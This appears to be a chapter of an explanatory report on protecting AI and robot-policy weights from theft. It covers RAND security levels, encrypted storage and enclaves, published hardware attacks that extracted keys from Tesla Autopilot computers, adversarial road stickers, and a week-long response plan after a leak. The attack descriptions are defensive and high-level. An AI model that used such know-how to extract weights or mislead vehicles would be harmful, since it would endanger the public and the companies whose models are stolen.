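| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access | 2 |
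| 4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Standard operations, which the leading states can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states | The handful of operations they give top priority | 8 |

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. According to RAND's announcement of the report (2024), they gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than an 80% chance.

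These estimates are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. According to RAND, some thought Level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Many of the national security experts said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known thefts would understate the threat from states.

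#### Level 3

At Level 3, a developer keeps the weights on a few dedicated machines and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. More than one person must approve sensitive access. The developer also limits the number of queries per set of credentials.

In August 2026, RAND researchers turned this outline into a detailed proposal, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. It contains 262 controls, adapted from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and addresses 31 attack methods that the researchers consider highly feasible. They expect that a company could introduce the controls in steps over six to 12 months.

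Covering all 31 methods matters because a thief needs only one. If a company blocks each method 99% of the time, an attacker who tries them all has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the outcomes are independent. Extra layers of protection reduce this risk. Two independent layers that each fail one time in ten fail together one time in 100. Real layers fail together more often, because one bribed administrator may be able to bypass several.

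Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, but not an intelligence agency, which may know of software flaws that nobody else has found and have methods years ahead of public research. Stopping an agency would take Level 4, where a developer builds restrictions into hardware at critical points instead of trusting software alone. In 2024, RAND considered Level 5 impossible to achieve, especially for models connected to the internet. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first version of a standard for Level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but companies still have to build systems that meet it.

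No leading developer appears to have publicly claimed a particular RAND level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies at roughly Level 3. This is an outsider's estimate, and an incident described in the same commentary suggests it may be too high. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but Level 3 should cover weaknesses in contractor access.

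#### Small files are harder to guard

Some of the stricter protections depend on weight files being very large. If hardware limits a server's output to one megabyte per second, a thief needs 23 days to copy a two-terabyte language model, which gives the company time to notice. At that rate, a seven-gigabyte robot policy takes less than two hours to copy, and a ten-megabyte policy takes ten seconds. Nevo and colleagues wrote their scheme for large language models and similar systems. They expected most of it to apply to other frontier models that are large and constantly online, which many robot policies are not.

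A model's design is even smaller than its weights. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and many more people need to know it than need to copy the weights. RAND later extended the scheme to design know-how and found this know-how far harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### When the attacker owns the machine

The owner of a delivery robot, car or phone that runs a policy on its own processor can open the device and work on it for months without anyone noticing. The device must be able to read the policy's weights, but the maker has to prevent whoever has the device from reading them.

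A device with encrypted storage keeps the weights scrambled and decrypts them when it starts, so someone who removes the storage chip gets an unreadable file. However, the device also needs the key, and in a simple design the decrypted weights stay in ordinary memory while the policy runs.

A secure enclave is a part of the processor that the device's other software can't read. It holds the key and decrypts the weights, and in the best designs it also runs the neural network. The equivalent in data centres is called confidential computing. RAND's experts strongly supported it, but in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for production use.

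With remote inference, the policy runs on the company's server, so the weights never reach the robot.

| Protection | Delay | Connection needed | Main expense | What someone holding the device can still try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Usually some extra time at start-up | None, unless a server supplies the key | Some engineering; many processors already have the hardware | Finding the key, or reading the memory while the policy runs |
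| Secure enclave | Small if the enclave includes the chip that runs the network; possibly large if it doesn't | Usually none, unless a server supplies the key | A suitable chip in every device | Attacking the chip itself |
| Remote inference | A network round trip for every action | Constant | Mobile data and server time | Querying the policy or interfering with the link |

Remote inference protects the weights best from the robot's owner, but it works poorly for a moving machine. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot travels 15 centimetres during a 100-millisecond round trip and 4.5 metres during a three-second loss of signal. It would also have to send 288,000 images a day, or 28.8 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes each. If mobile data costs $1 per gigabyte, a fleet of 10,000 robots would spend $288,000 a day to send them.

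The company could protect the route planner, which can tolerate delays, by running it on a server and keeping only a small policy for steering and braking on the robot. But a thief could still access that small policy, which decides whether the robot stops at the canal.

Giving each robot its own key offers limited protection. A stolen key then decrypts the file on only one robot, but every robot has the same weights, so an attacker needs to extract them from only one. Suppose each of the 10,000 robots has a one in 10,000 chance per year of falling into the hands of someone who extracts its weights. The chance that this happens to at least one robot in a year is 63%.

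### Recoveries from Tesla's computers

The best-documented attempts to extract weights from a commercial vehicle involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The targeted networks interpret camera images, and the researchers did not establish whether Tesla trained them with reinforcement learning. But the problem of hiding a weight file inside a product is the same however the weights were trained.

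Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes what researchers learned after gaining full control of a Model S's Autopilot computer, whose software was not encrypted. They studied the networks that detect rain and lane markings, then used images to interfere with the automatic wipers and made small changes to the road surface to mislead the car about its lane. According to The Register (2019), a few stickers on the road could make the car swerve, potentially towards oncoming traffic.

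Tesla had fixed the remote break-in that the same laboratory demonstrated in 2018. However, for the wiper and lane attacks, the researchers needed access to only one car to study the software, and could then attack another without breaking into it. Fixing the break-in therefore does not fully address a leak, because the attacker keeps what they learned.

In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented a hardware attack that gave them full control of a later Autopilot computer. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) reports that they could extract any code and user data, as well as a key unique to that computer. They had bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*, and Notebookcheck puts the cost of their tools at 600 euros. The weakest class of attacker in RAND's scheme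 could afford those tools, although the researchers were much more skilled than attackers in that class.

Tesla's newer computers protect weights in several layers. The company's servers supply a key, and the car decrypts the weights only inside the secure memory of the chip that runs the networks. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues still broke into the newest generation with much the same attack. They list the key that encrypts the weights among the things an attacker can extract, though the chip's most basic keys seemed to be safe. This is weaker evidence than a decrypted weight file, but it shows that an enclave's protection also depends on how the rest of the device handles keys.

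Kühnapfel and colleagues point out that such access has uses besides theft. Outsiders can examine a car's data after a crash, check for privacy violations or look for adversarial weaknesses. They warn that opportunities for this kind of independent analysis are disappearing.

#### Did Tesla have to open-source Autopilot?

In their paper on simulated football, Casper and colleagues give a different account of how Tencent's researchers gained access. They write that software licences required Tesla to open-source Autopilot in 2019, and that this made the system easy to attack. The public record contradicts most of this.

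Tesla's cars contain Linux and BusyBox, free programs under the GPL, a licence that requires a company distributing them to offer their source code. Kühn and Sandler (2018) explain in *Congratulations to Tesla on Their First Public Step Toward GPL Compliance* that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces such licences, had been pressing Tesla to comply since June 2013. Tesla published an incomplete set of source code in May 2018.

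That release did not include the Autopilot software, as MyBroadband's *Tesla releases source code* (2018) reported. Tesla's website lists published code for the operating system and start-up software of its self-driving computers, but no driving software or neural networks. In October 2019, the Software Freedom Conservancy was still looking for new ways to resolve the dispute.

Tencent Keen Security Lab says it made its findings through reverse engineering and debugging, and The Register dates the discovery of the flaws to 2017 and 2018. In this case, then, researchers broke into a closed product. Casper and colleagues are still right that, in general, a licence can oblige a developer to publish code, but the Tesla case isn't evidence that such a licence exposed a driving policy.

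### Why a leak lasts

A company can't revoke a stolen weight file the way it can replace a stolen password. It can't make the thief delete the file, and if the thief posts it online, nobody can recall the copies that others download. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

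If the weights leak, a company can replace the policy on its robots, but the fastest ways of doing so change it least. A policy made by training the leaked weights a little further will be similar to the stolen one, so attacks developed on the stolen policy may still work. Stickers designed using OpenVLA, for example, badly impaired models derived from it. Training from new random weights takes longer and should produce a less similar policy, though it may still share weaknesses with the old one, as separately trained Atari policies did.

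The leaked file therefore loses value gradually. Once the company replaces the policy, the thief still has a surrogate for the new one.

If one thief has the weights and keeps them private, the company should continue to guard its other copies. Once anyone can download the weights, guarding those copies achieves nothing, and the company should put that effort into the robots' behaviour instead.

### The week after a leak

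Suppose the delivery company runs 10,000 robots with the same weights, and learns that someone has copied the weight file from one of its servers. Each robot makes 40 crossings a day, so the fleet makes 400,000.

The company first has to find out what else the thief took. If the file was encrypted and the decryption key is safe, the thief cannot read the weights. The theft is far more serious if the thief also has the key for signing software updates, because they may be able to put their own weights on the robots. The company can change passwords and server keys the same day, but changing the signing key takes longer if the robots must first install an update that makes them accept a new one. Meanwhile, the company can close its update channel, save the server logs and block the route the thief used.

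By Tuesday it can begin to limit the damage a wrong action would do by lowering the robots' speed, routing them away from the canal, and relying more on any emergency brake that uses a distance sensor instead of the leaked network. People can also approve the most dangerous crossings. If these are 3% of all crossings, operators have to check 12,000 a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes 100 hours, or 13 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking every crossing would take more than 400 people.

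Stopping the whole fleet is safer, but if each robot earns $100 a day, the company loses $1 million a day. It might still stop the fleet if the thief could alter the robots' software or if somebody had already caused a serious accident. The decision is harder after a leak with no sign of an attack, and depends mainly on how much harm one robot can do.

Midweek, the company's engineers should attack their own policy. They have the same weights as the thief, plus the simulated city and records of real journeys. They can search for stickers that work on the policy, find where in the city these would be most dangerous, and restrict the robots there.

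A company can also watch for attacks in progress. Suppose its robots make 400,000 crossings a day, spread evenly over 5,000 places, and normally make one wrong move in 10,000 crossings, or about 40 a day. If these errors are independent, two will happen at the same place on the same day by chance about once every six days, and three about once every six years. The company should send someone to look at any place with three errors in a day. The cause may be ice, roadworks or an attacker's sticker.

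A company can realistically replace the policy within the week only if it already has another one. Ideally, the reserve policy would be trained from a different base model, though few companies would want to pay for a second policy they hope never to use. Delivering it is easy because the robots can download it overnight in their depots. A seven-gigabyte file takes about 19 minutes at 50 megabits per second.

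Testing takes much longer. If 100 robots try the reserve policy for two days, they make 8,000 crossings. Even if nothing goes wrong, the company can be 95% confident only that serious failures happen less often than once in about 2,700 crossings. At that rate, the full fleet could have 150 serious failures a day. Simulator tests can add millions of crossings, but only in situations the simulator includes. The company may well decide that an untested replacement is more dangerous than a tested policy whose weights have leaked.

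Without a reserve policy, the robots will probably keep the same weights all week but move more slowly and take safer routes. The engineers can use the stickers they found to begin training a replacement. Before releasing it, they should develop new attacks against the leaked file and test them on the replacement, because the thief can do the same.
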